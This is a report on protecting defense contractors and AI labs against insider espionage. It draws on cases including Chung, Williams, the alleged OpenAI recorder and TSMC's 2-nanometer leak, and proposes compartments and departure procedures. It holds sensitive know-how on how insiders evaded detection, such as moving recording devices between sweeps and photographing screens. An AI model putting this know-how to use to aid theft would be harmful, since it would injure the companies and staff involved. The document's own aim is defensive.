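Vetting covers a person's ties as of the day of the check, but a foreign intelligence service can approach that person at any time afterwards. Defense contractors therefore have a counterintelligence office, which detects and counters attempts by foreign states or rivals to recruit or place insiders. At a small contractor, the office may be one security officer who also manages badges and safes. Firms with classified contracts must follow a federal rulebook, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, checks most of them for compliance.

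### The work, step by step

Suppose a company makes radars for military drones. Its counterintelligence office first works out what a foreign intelligence service would want, which may not be what the company values most. If a rival state has failed for years to copy one amplifier, it may want the amplifier's design more than the finished radar. Thirty of the company's 2,000 employees understand the amplifier, and the office gives them most of its attention.

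The office then briefs staff. Employees with clearances get a briefing before they see classified information and a refresher every year. The amplifier engineers learn most from hearing about recruitment approaches made to people in their own field.

An employee gets an email from a consulting firm offering $500 for an hour's call about cooling amplifiers. She forwards it to the counterintelligence office, which asks her colleagues whether they received it too and sends the sender's address and questions to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The company must report suspicious contacts, which include any attempt by a person of any nationality to get classified information without authorization or to compromise a cleared employee.

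She also reports a trip to a foreign conference before she leaves. The office tells her about known risks there and lends her an empty laptop. When she returns, the office asks who took an interest in her work, whether anyone offered to pay for another visit, and whether the laptop was ever out of her sight. These questions work better than asking whether anything suspicious happened, because a skilled recruiter's approach doesn't feel suspicious.

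Specialist teams sweep sensitive rooms for listening devices. They scan for radio signals, but a recorder that saves sound to a memory card may not send any. Another detector can find electronic components even when they are switched off. This detector is little help near a television, which is full of such components, so somebody has to look behind the set.

If an employee seems to be responding to a recruitment approach, the office opens an inquiry. It might compare his travel reports with his leave records and check which files he has opened. It has to work quietly, because a suspect who hears of the inquiry can destroy evidence or leave the country. The company must promptly tell the FBI about any actual, probable or possible espionage, and the FBI can seek warrants for phone and bank records that the company can't get itself.

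### What contractors report, and what they get back

DCSA received more than 32,000 suspicious contact reports in one recent year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, its director, David Cattler, said in remarks published by DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. The figure for fiscal year 2021 was nearly 24,000, according to HSToday. The increase may reflect more approaches, better-briefed staff or both. Since only about one report in ten is serious, an office that makes people feel foolish for reporting a harmless email will soon miss the serious reports too.

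Résumés sent to cleared companies were the most common method in the agency's latest annual threat report, making up 28 percent of reported attempts to collect information, according to DCSA's announcement of the report (DCSA, 2026). Exploitation of experts, for example through paid consultations, made up 21 percent, and exploitation of business relationships 16 percent. Email was the main channel, used in 32 percent of incidents. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43 percent of incidents, so a company that focuses only on that region would miss more than half.

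These figures cover only approaches that somebody noticed and reported. A résumé stays in the hiring department's inbox, but a friendship leaves no such record, and an employee who has accepted an offer won't report it. The methods that work best may therefore be rare in the data.

Contractors get threat information from DCSA in return for their reports. When a company reports an odd email, the agency may see that the same sender wrote to 40 companies. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, a DCSA official says the agency uses the reports to identify the technologies, companies and people most at risk. The agency also works closely with the FBI, so a contractor's security officer can call someone who already knows the company and can bring in investigators.

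### How Chung and Williams got through

Dongfan Chung, an engineer born in China, joined Rockwell in 1973 and moved to Boeing when it bought Rockwell's space business in 1996. He worked on the space shuttle and held a Secret clearance. By 1979 he was corresponding with contacts in China, and between 1985 and 2003 he traveled there several times to lecture on the shuttle and other programs. In September 2006 FBI agents searched his California home and found more than 250,000 pages of documents from Boeing, Rockwell and other companies. In 2009 a judge convicted him of economic espionage and of acting as an agent of China, and in 2010 sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison.

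The company missed Chung at the travel debriefing, where someone could have asked who had invited him to lecture, who had paid and what he had shown the audience. He might have lied, but the company could then have checked his answers. The rules required much less at the time, since cleared contractor staff have had to report all personal foreign travel only since the early 2020s. The FBI eventually reached Chung through a connection that neither employer could have made alone. Agents investigating Chi Mak, an engineer at a different company, found a letter to Chung from a Chinese aviation official.

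Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are tools for breaking into computers through software flaws. Its customers are the US government and close allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams copied at least eight exploit components from secure networks and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million.

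The company learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked and put Williams in charge of the inquiry, which ruled out an outside break-in. Williams spoke to FBI agents several times, explained how a thief could get tools off the secure network, and went on selling. A developer he had dismissed later told reporters that the company had scapegoated him for a leak. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

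Briefings and contact reports couldn't have caught him, because he would not have reported his own customer. The inquiry failed because the company didn't first list everyone who could reach the leaked product and bar them all from running the inquiry. If ten people have access and one is the thief, choosing one of them at random to investigate carries a 10 percent chance of appointing the thief. Companies tend instead to pick a senior person who knows the product, and such a person usually has the widest access.

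### What labs tell their staff

OpenAI was already warning its employees about recruitment before the FBI arrested one of them in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In one training scenario, a spy who brings a child to a San Francisco playground repeatedly meets an employee who is also there with a child, and asks about the employee's work during friendly small talk. Other warnings cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and attempts at seduction. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

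Warnings are only useful if employees report what they notice. The employee at the playground can't tell a spy from a nosy parent, but a security team might if two employees described the same stranger. A lab therefore needs a quick way for employees to report odd conversations, and it should make clear that reporting one won't count against them.

It also has to decide what staff must report. A rule covering all foreign contacts would swamp the lab: if 400 foreign employees each phone home once a week, they make about 20,000 contacts a year. A rule covering all job offers would fail too, since few people tell their employer that they may leave, and managers could use the reports to hold on to staff. The lab should instead ask about four kinds of approach, in which someone

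- presses for details of unpublished work
- offers to pay for information
- asks the employee to keep the contact secret
- makes an offer on behalf of a foreign government or a company it controls

The résumé figure suggests that recruiters need a briefing too. Suppose a lab gets 100,000 applications a year, ten of them from spies sent by a foreign intelligence service. A screen that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest applicants would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the lab screens only its 1,000 finalists, and all ten spies are among them, the same screen catches nine spies and flags about ten honest people, and a small team can investigate those roughly 19 cases properly.

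### The recorder at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account of his conduct comes from prosecutors.

They allege that between August 17 and September 16 he used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, where outside partners usually met its staff, and what was scheduled in one room that day. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the complaint, adds that cameras recorded him near the room eight times in September. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that a chatbot account linked to his wife allegedly contained questions about building and hiding a recorder, listening remotely and encrypting the contents.

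On September 30, OpenAI staff checking an executive conference room found a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. Investigators think it had been there for about two days. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) describes it as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, from the Chinese manufacturer Seeed Studio. The company put a camera in the room, and on October 5 the camera allegedly filmed Alfozan, who wasn't authorized to enter, checking behind the television. Later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, along with his wallet and identity card.

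OpenAI examined the device, identified a suspect and went to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. It then coordinated his dismissal with investigators, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, and fired him on the day of the arrest. OpenAI watched the suspect without alerting him and left the arrest to the government, which is how a contractor's office should handle an inquiry.

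Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of a narrow offense, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The grand jury indictment of October 27 covers only September 28 to October 5, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. But prosecutors later said he had recorded meetings throughout September, which would mean he started weeks before anyone planted the device that OpenAI found. He allegedly made AI transcripts, filed them by date and uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. The recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to the Financial Times, as relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

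Prosecutors also described his ties to Saudi Arabia. A member of the royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there, and before his arrest he bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk on October 19. His lawyers replied that he had an interview for US citizenship on November 6. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail and refuse him travel documents, UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports.

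The defense presents Alfozan as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. William Pernik, his first lawyer, told The National that the government had shared no evidence of trade secret theft or work for a foreign state, and that a person's birthplace proves nothing. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work as a foreign agent. On November 24 Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case did not, at that point, involve a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

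At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer may have had a legitimate reason to hold such material. The court set the trial for January 20, 2027, though the defense planned to seek a delay. By December, prosecutors had asked a judge to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

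### What sweeps and contact reports could have caught

OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But even if its owner opens no files, a recorder in an executive conference room can capture algorithmic insights and business plans.

If a recorder stays in place and every sweep would find it, it runs on average for half the interval between sweeps, or about 15 days with monthly sweeps and three and a half days with weekly ones. An insider can avoid detection for longer by removing the recorder after each meeting. If it is in the room only a fifth of the time, a sweep at a random moment has a 20 percent chance of finding it, and weekly sweeps would take five weeks on average to do so. If the prosecution is right about September, something like this may have happened at OpenAI.

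The lab should therefore search a room just before a sensitive meeting and keep it locked or watched until the meeting starts. It can also disable the USB ports on televisions, which could power a recorder indefinitely. These measures don't stop an invited participant from recording on a phone, so the lab should ban phones from its most sensitive meetings.

A contact rule might have revealed the Saudi approaches earlier. At a defense contractor, a cleared engineer would have had to report an offer from a member of a foreign royal family. Alfozan might not have complied, but some of his ties were public. According to the Financial Times account in Antena 3, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco that September. Such ties would have justified a conversation about what he could discuss,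 though they don't prove disloyalty and a company that does business with Saudi Arabia might value them. A technology control plan wouldn't have restricted him, because he had been a permanent resident since 2020 and so wasn't a foreign person under the export rules.

### What a lab without classified contracts can get

DCSA's service is built around companies that hold classified contracts, but other companies can use part of it.

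| Help from the government | Can a lab without classified contracts get it? |
|---|---|
| Published threat reports and training material | Yes |
| Advice on travel risks | Yes, for example through the State Department's Overseas Security Advisory Council, which US companies can join |
| A contact at the local FBI office | Yes; any company can report suspected espionage |
| A DCSA agent who knows the company and its technology | No |
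| Classified warnings about a planned approach | Generally no, unless someone at the lab holds a clearance and needs to know |
| Intelligence about a named employee | Rarely, and only if the FBI decides to share it |

The DCSA official quoted by Air University calls the agency's best practices "free for the taking". They cover personnel, physical and computer security as well as insider threats, so a lab doesn't need to invent its own briefings, though it does need to adapt DCSA's. The agency's report lists aeronautic systems and software among the most sought-after technologies, but a lab can't tell from those categories which of its training methods a foreign service wants. Its own researchers have to identify the results a rival would most like to explain.

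A lab also lacks the pooled reports that let DCSA notice one sender writing to 40 companies. Labs could create a modest version by sharing the email addresses and fake company names that strangers use and the questions they ask. The list would leave out the employees who were approached, so it would carry little of the blacklisting risk of a termination registry. The partnerships ordered in the White House's June memorandum could host the list and add what the government knows.

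The FBI contact is worth arranging in advance. The arrest came nine days after OpenAI found the recorder, and the suspect's flight was due to leave three days after that. A lab that first has to work out whom to call and debate whether to call at all could easily lose that much time.

### Who checks the investigators

DCSA inspects contractors' security offices. In fiscal year 2025, it carried out over 4,600 security reviews with a little over 470 staff and documented more than 800 violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also found that DCSA needed to manage its risks better. Periodic reviews can confirm that a company has a procedure for inquiries, but they are much less likely to reveal that the person running an inquiry is the thief.

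A lab without classified contracts doesn't have even that inspector. Its security staff may be able to read messages, film rooms and search bags, and they could use those powers to hide their own theft or to pursue a critic. Opening an inquiry into an employee should require the agreement of two people, one from outside the security team. The lab should record investigators' searches in a log they can't edit, and someone who reports to the board should read it. If executives or security staff could have leaked the material, an outside law firm should run the inquiry.

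Software that flags suspicious employees adds the danger of treating anger as a sign of theft. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from an association of intelligence contractors and agencies, sensibly advises that human analysts make the decisions and that several departments share control of the program. But it also suggests watching for disengagement, including changes in the tone of an employee's messages. A researcher angry about a safety decision would set off the same alarm as one planning a theft, so mood alone should never be enough to open an inquiry.

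Courts check the government's investigators, but often only after the accused have been harmed. FBI director Kash Patel said the recorder at OpenAI was allegedly meant to capture discussions of its superintelligence technology, and the director of national intelligence spoke of national security implications. Weeks later, prosecutors conceded they knew of no evidence of espionage. In 2015 the Justice Department charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sharing the design of a restricted device with China. It dropped the case four months later, after other physicists explained that his diagrams showed something else. AI research is at least as easy to misread, so a lab that refers an employee to the FBI should include a written account of what the material is, who was entitled to have it and how much is already public.

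## Dividing know-how so that no one holds all of it

Investigators usually find a recruited employee only after some secrets have leaked. Chipmakers limit the loss by dividing a manufacturing process among thousands of people who each know only a small part. This section's main example is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### How TSMC divides its secrets

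An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over several months. Separate groups print the patterns, etch them, add layers and clean the surface. An etching engineer knows the gases, pressures and timings for a few steps and can do the job without knowing the rest. Some engineers need to know more of the process, such as integration engineers, who make the steps work together, and yield engineers, who trace faulty chips to the step that spoiled them.

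TSMC also has to keep its customers' designs apart, because it makes chips for companies that compete with each other. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, its certified controls cover every step from preparing a design for production to scrapping wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Scrap needs protection because a rival could take a rejected chip apart and study the design. A committee that includes the heads of research, operations, personnel and legal affairs reviews the rules every quarter, so some of the reviewers also have to work under the rules.

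Chip plants commonly label documents by sensitivity, record who prints them, block USB ports and disable phone cameras on site. These measures make copying harder, but they don't stop someone from writing the information down. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged former Samsung employees with passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. The prosecutors said one of them had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook. If so, that person could see far more of the process than work on a single step required.

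### The register of trade secrets

TSMC relies mainly on secrecy to protect its processes, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Case* (2025), which draws on Taiwan's Liberty Times. A patent lasts 20 years and requires the owner to publish the invention, while a trade secret has no time limit. To enforce a trade secret in Taiwan, the owner must show that the information is secret and has economic value, and that the company took reasonable measures to protect it.

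TSMC launched its Trade Secret Registration System in 2013 to record employees' innovations. That year, Taiwan introduced prison terms of up to ten years for stealing trade secrets for use abroad. In 2024 TSMC added a management center that, among other services, combines registrations and watches for misuse. TrendForce reports that the system can also analyze engineers' backgrounds and that it covers customers and suppliers, partly to keep other companies' secrets out of TSMC's own work.

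The legal test suggests what an entry needs to record if it is to serve as evidence:

| What the entry records | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| A title and the location of the files, but not the secret itself | Exactly what the defendant took |
| The date and the inventors | The company had the secret before the defendant or a rival did |
| The cost of the work and the gain from it | Economic value |
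| A sensitivity label and a list of people with access | The company limited the secret to those who needed it |
| Each person's signed acknowledgment | The defendant knew it was secret |

The date of a register entry matters most, because a company that first describes its secret after a theft may be suspected of fitting the description to whatever the defendant took. California, where many labs would sue, requires the owner to identify a trade secret with reasonable particularity before demanding the defendant's documents. A lab with a register could do that in days.

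TSMC registers innovations from across the company and goes to court over quite small pieces of know-how. In *刑事裁定 114年度刑營秘聲字第2號*, a ruling of Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, the claimed secrets include the material and thickness of a protective layer, the recipe for a cleaning solution and quality figures for individual factories. In another case, *刑事裁定 115年度刑營聲字第5號*, TSMC said it protected its secrets through strict controls on remote connections to its servers and confidentiality contracts with employees. The court let the accused and his lawyer read the sensitive files only on the court's premises and equipment, without copying or photographing them. American courts can issue similar orders, so a lab that fears exposing its methods at trial has some protection.

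An entry in a trade-secret register proves little by itself. If a lab registers a training method as secret but leaves the code in a folder that every employee can open, the entry helps the defendant in a lawsuit over that method. The register also lists the lab's best secrets in one place, so the lab should let each team see only its own entries.

### The 2-nanometer case

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary. Tokyo Electron makes machines for etching, coating and cleaning wafers, and Chen wanted to win it more orders for TSMC's newest processes. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential information about etching in the 2-nanometer process, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year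 sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that they met in restaurants and private homes. Chen had the engineers log in to TSMC's database remotely and used a phone to photograph more than ten files on the screen. Nobody had to send a file or carry one past a guard, so blocking USB ports or limiting outgoing data would not have stopped them.

A third TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, gave him information about another process. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that the ruling refers to a 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometer) process that TSMC was still developing. Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) describes it as 14-nanometer technology, but that is less likely because TSMC calls its own process of that older generation 16-nanometer.

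TSMC's internal monitoring flagged "abnormal access" to confidential files by the engineers, and the company filed a complaint on July 8, 2025. By then the leak had lasted up to two years. Logs can show which files an engineer opened, but not whether the engineer photographed the screen, so monitoring has to include checking whether the engineer had a reason to open the file.

More evidence came from the supplier. Lu Yi-yin, who worked for Tokyo Electron Taiwan, deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs. When she discovered that the files had somehow been restored, she told her employer, which told investigators. TSMC's secrets were also still in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, and prosecutors charged the subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen.

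The charges rested on Taiwan's National Security Act. Since 2022, the act has allowed prison sentences of up to 12 years for misusing trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which include chipmaking below 14 nanometers. The law professor Chang Chung-hsin (2026) notes in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* that lawmakers had China in mind. However, TSMC's two prominent leak cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor.

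The court gave its verdict on April 27, 2026:

| Defendant | Sentence | Status at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 10 years in prison | Final; the Supreme Court rejected his appeal on July 30 |
| Chen Wei-chieh | 6 years in prison | Final; the Supreme Court rejected his appeal on July 30 |
| Wu Ping-chun | 3 years in prison | Final; he did not appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | 2 years in prison | Final; he did not appeal |
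| Lu Yi-yin | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million | Appeal pending |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$150 million fine (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million | The company said it would not appeal |

Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. Bruyas reports that Wu and Ko got shorter sentences because they confessed and TSMC forgave them in writing. Taipei Times (2026) describes the case as the first corporate indictment under the act for leaking these technologies.

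### Whether the fragments were useful

Soon after the arrests, a senior Taiwanese official called the leak "not critical" because TSMC divides its key processes so thoroughly that another company couldn't use one part alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s 2nm leak is considered ‘not critical’*. Early reports suggested the data was meant for Rapidus, a Japanese startup developing its own 2-nanometer chips. Paul Liu, the government's representative on TSMC's board, replied that Rapidus had licensed a different process from IBM and probably couldn't use TSMC's secrets immediately. The reported verdict doesn't mention Rapidus, and TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its subsidiary.

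The court nevertheless found that Chen had endangered Taiwan's economic security by creating a risk of further leaks. TSMC also treats fragments as more serious when it is suing. In the case over remote access controls, which concerned a much older process, it argued that a competitor could copy TSMC's successes and learn much faster. Both sides had reasons to slant their assessments. Officials wanted to calm customers and investors, while a company suing over a trade secret has to show that the secret is valuable.

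The value of a fragment depends on what the recipient already has. Etching data would do little for a startup with a different process, but Tokyo Electron builds etching machines and already had nearly everything else it needed to use the information. Prosecutors said the photographs were meant to help it evaluate and improve those machines.

In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). If the allegation is true, the damage depends partly on how many of the neighboring production steps Chinese factories have already mastered.

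### Suppliers' engineers

*TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025) reports that industry veterans saw no clear reason for Tokyo Electron to steal from TSMC, because customers already showed the company their technology plans for the next ten years and it risked losing one of its largest buyers. But *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Chan, 2026) reports that the judge found Chen had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work. An employee can steal to win an order even if the supplier is honest.

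A chipmaker should therefore give a supplier's engineer data only about the machine that engineer services, and only on the chipmaker's own computer. The engineer's requests for anything else should go through one named contact. Chen avoided any such channel by going to his friends. The contract should also let the chipmaker check the supplier's storage for files that don't belong there.

Labs depend on suppliers in much the same way. A chip designer's engineer who comes to speed up a training run may ask for the training code, which reveals how the model is built. The lab can often give her a small test program with the same bottleneck instead.

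### RAND's ladder of separation

In a lab, a compartment is a body of information open only to a list of named people who need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments stricter at each of their insight levels from the second up. They illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who decides what training data to collect next. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

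| Level | What separates the teams | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker gets from her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, once an employee has logged in | The full recipe | Every team's insights |
| 2 | Managers who share only what a colleague needs | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's lead | Her team's material and the summary |
| 3 | Codenames, access lists enforced by software, and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment | A summary through a logged channel, with an alert for the first transfer | The same, but requests to many compartments set off an alarm |
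| 4 | Separate encryption keys, and software that tracks copies of protected files | A summary with a hidden mark, after two people approve it | The same, but the mark links a leaked copy to her |
| 5 | Separate buildings, suppliers and staff | A summary that two people hand over on a storage device, after a security officer has reviewed it | Her own compartment's material, with no network path to any other |

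The second level costs little, but it relies on colleagues to refuse each other's requests, and Wu and Ko didn't refuse even a former colleague. Starting at the third level, software can block a friend's request, though it can't stop an authorized person from showing the friend what is on their screen.

An attacker with full control of Dr. Chen's servers would still find the summary from the other compartment, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues overstate the protection of the fourth level when they write that the attacker learns nothing about that compartment. One summary may be harmless, but twenty answers to well-chosen questions could reveal most of a recipe. The owner of a compartment should keep every summary that leaves it and reread them together before approving another.

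The suggestions for the fourth level also include canary traps, in which each person gets a slightly different version of a document so that a leaked copy identifies who leaked it. The examples are altered training recipes and parameter settings. Such changes could spoil an honest colleague's experiment, so a lab would do better to vary the wording.

### Dividing one training project

Suppose 130 people work on a new model, and the lab's secret is a combination of methods that halves the computing power it needs. The lab might divide the project like this:

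| Compartment | What it protects | People |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which texts to use, in what proportions and order | 25 |
| Design | The structure of the model and the settings that control its learning | 15 |
| Infrastructure | How to spread the run across thousands of chips and recover from faults | 40 |
| Later training | The tasks and rewards that turn the raw model into a useful assistant | 30 |
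| Evaluation | Private tests and their results | 16 |
| All of the above | The complete method | 4 |

The last row lists two lead researchers and two senior engineers. The leads must weigh the parts against each other, for example when deciding whether to use computing power for a larger model or for more data. The engineers diagnose failures, as yield engineers do in chipmaking. If the model's errors suddenly increase at night, the cause may be bad text, an unstable setting or a broken chip, and someone who can examine only one of these may blame the wrong one.

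Most other people can use another group's work without learning how it was done. An analyst in the design group who forecasts the model's performance has to know how well each mixture of data worked, but the data group can label the mixtures 1 to 12 instead of describing them. People in later training can often work with the raw model through an interface, and evaluators need only the model's answers.

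The file that starts the training run is harder to divide, because it normally lists every setting and data source. Each group could supply its part as an encrypted package that only the cluster's software can open. An administrator who can read the cluster's memory could still recover the whole recipe, so the lab should put that access under dual control.

A rough calculation shows how much the division helps. Assume each of the 130 people has a 1 percent chance, independent of the others, of leaking everything they know to the same rival. If everyone knows the whole method, the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73 percent. With the division, the chance falls to about 4 percent. This combines a 3.9 percent chance that one of the four people who know the whole method leaks it and a 0.3 percent chance that the rival collects the data, design, infrastructure and later-training parts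 from different people.

The chance that something leaks is still 73 percent, because dividing the know-how doesn't make anyone more loyal. A foreign intelligence service will also look for the four rather than choose targets at random, so the lab should vet them most thoroughly and focus most of its counterintelligence office's attention on them.

The calculation also assumes that a rival needs every part. Suppose most of the saving comes from one idea in the design compartment. Nineteen people know it, including the four, so the chance that it leaks is 17 percent. If only five of the 15 designers need the idea, the lab can restrict it to a smaller compartment inside the first and reduce the chance to 9 percent.

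### AI assistants that search everything

An internal AI assistant can undo these divisions by answering employees' questions from code, meeting notes and messages. The software typically indexes all the documents in advance, using an account that can open every one of them. If it then checks only whether an employee may use the assistant, a data researcher can ask why the latest run needed so little computing power and receive an explanation assembled from four compartments. The file logs record only the assistant's account because she has not opened any restricted files herself.

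The lab can make the assistant check whether the person asking may read each document, but three weaknesses remain:

- Employees often keep access to old files they have forgotten or never knew about, and a good search tool will find them.
- A lead researcher may ask for a summary of the whole project and save it in a shared folder, where the assistant can quote it to anyone.
- If the lab trains the assistant on internal documents, some of their contents end up in its weights, where no access list applies.

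The lab should therefore build a separate index for each compartment and run every search with the permissions of the person who asked. Each answer should carry the restrictions of the documents it draws on, as the file-tracking software at RAND's fourth level passes restrictions on to copies. A model trained on one compartment's documents should serve only that compartment. These rules are harder to apply where most of the code sits in one shared repository, as it does at OpenAI.

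AI agents that write code need the same limits. An agent should have access only to the compartment its current task requires, even if the person who started it can enter several. Otherwise an agent working for one of the four could copy a secret setting into code that the whole company reads. An agent also shouldn't carry memories from one compartment to another.

Outside AI assistants are a simpler problem, because the text staff enter leaves the company. Samsung banned its staff from using them on company devices in 2023, after engineers uploaded internal code to ChatGPT. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out external cloud coding assistants for protected insights at their fourth level.

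### Why a partial leak hurts a lab more

Someone who steals the settings for one etching step still needs the steps before and after it, which the owner has tuned to particular machines and materials. Some of the machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies make them. A test can take weeks or months because the wafer must pass through the remaining steps before anyone knows whether the chip works. A rival with only part of the process may therefore spend years finding the rest.

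A rival lab that obtains one stolen training method is in much the same position as Tokyo Electron with the etching data, because it usually has the rest of a working training process already. It can add the method to its own code, try it on a small model and often know within days whether it helps. It can fill gaps from published research and its own experiments, and it doesn't need the victim's data or computer cluster.

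Some AI know-how resembles a chip manufacturing process. A system for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together may depend on one lab's hardware and on thousands of small fixes, so a thief with a tenth of the code may have little use for it. Knowledge of such systems is worth dividing among many people. An idea that fits into two sentences can't be usefully divided, so the lab can only limit how many people it tells.

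Even then, secrecy may not last, because outsiders can infer some methods from a released model's behavior. Each compartment should therefore have a review date, so that the lab stops restricting its own researchers once rivals know the method.

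## Handling departures and hires from rivals

Compartments limit how much a researcher knows, but she takes that knowledge with her when she leaves, often to a rival. If she also wants files, she has to copy them before the lab closes her accounts. CERT has found that many people who steal technical secrets copy them in roughly their last month on the job. A lab therefore needs a fixed procedure for everyone who resigns and a matching one for everyone it hires from a competitor.

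### When someone leaves

| When | What the lab does | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Day of notice | Reviews what the employee has downloaded, printed, uploaded and asked the internal AI assistant | Files already copied |
| Same day | Withdraws access to weights, protected projects and administrator rights, but leaves email and whatever the handover needs | Copying during the notice period |
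| Last week | Holds an exit interview | Forgotten accounts, papers and devices |
| Last day | Collects devices, closes all accounts and repeats the review | Copying after the first review |
| Last day | Gives the employee a written reminder of her duties | A later claim that she didn't know what was secret |
| One and three months later | Tests her old accounts and keys, and asks former colleagues about odd requests | Access that outlived the job, and favors from friends |

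The review takes judgment, because people also download files to finish a handover or save family photos. Ninety days of records are enough for most staff, but the lab should go back at least two years for anyone with access to weights or protected insights. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about 19 months before he resigned. A lab of 3,000 people that loses 15 percent a year would have about nine departures a week, and at four hours each, the basic reviews would occupy one person full time. If 60 of the 450 leavers had sensitive access and their reviews each took three more days, a second person would be busy for most of the year.

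If the lab marches out people who resign and stops their pay, other staff will hide their plans to leave for as long as they can. The lab should reduce access in the same way for everyone who resigns, wherever they are going, and pay them through the notice period. It should also suspend their keys and AI agents, as it would during mandatory leave. These steps don't stop a thief who copies material before resigning, so the review covers activity from before the resignation.

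In the exit interview, the interviewer should ask which personal accounts, phones and notebooks the employee has used for work, because it is easy to say no without thinking to a general question like "Do you have any confidential material?" The interviewer should also ask where she is going next, though she may decline to answer. If she says that old notes are still in her personal cloud storage, the lab should help her remove them under supervision and not accuse her, since an accusation would discourage others from speaking up. Before giving her laptop to someone else, the lab should copy the disk and keep the copy for a year, because suspicion may arise only when a rival releases a product.

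The written reminder should list the protected projects she worked on by title, taken from the register of trade secrets, and say that she may use her general skills and anything already public. It should mention that federal law lets her reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. An employer that leaves this notice out of its confidentiality agreements gives up some of the damages it could claim. The lab shouldn't use the occasion to demand new promises. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which people could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company.

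Follow-up after a departure is easy to neglect. Chen Li-ming got TSMC's secrets from former colleagues after he had left, so remaining employees need to know that a friend's access ends when that friend leaves.

### When someone arrives from a rival

The hiring lab has an incentive to be careless, because a competitor's files could save it months of work. The person who runs the intake procedure therefore shouldn't report to the team that wants the new hire.

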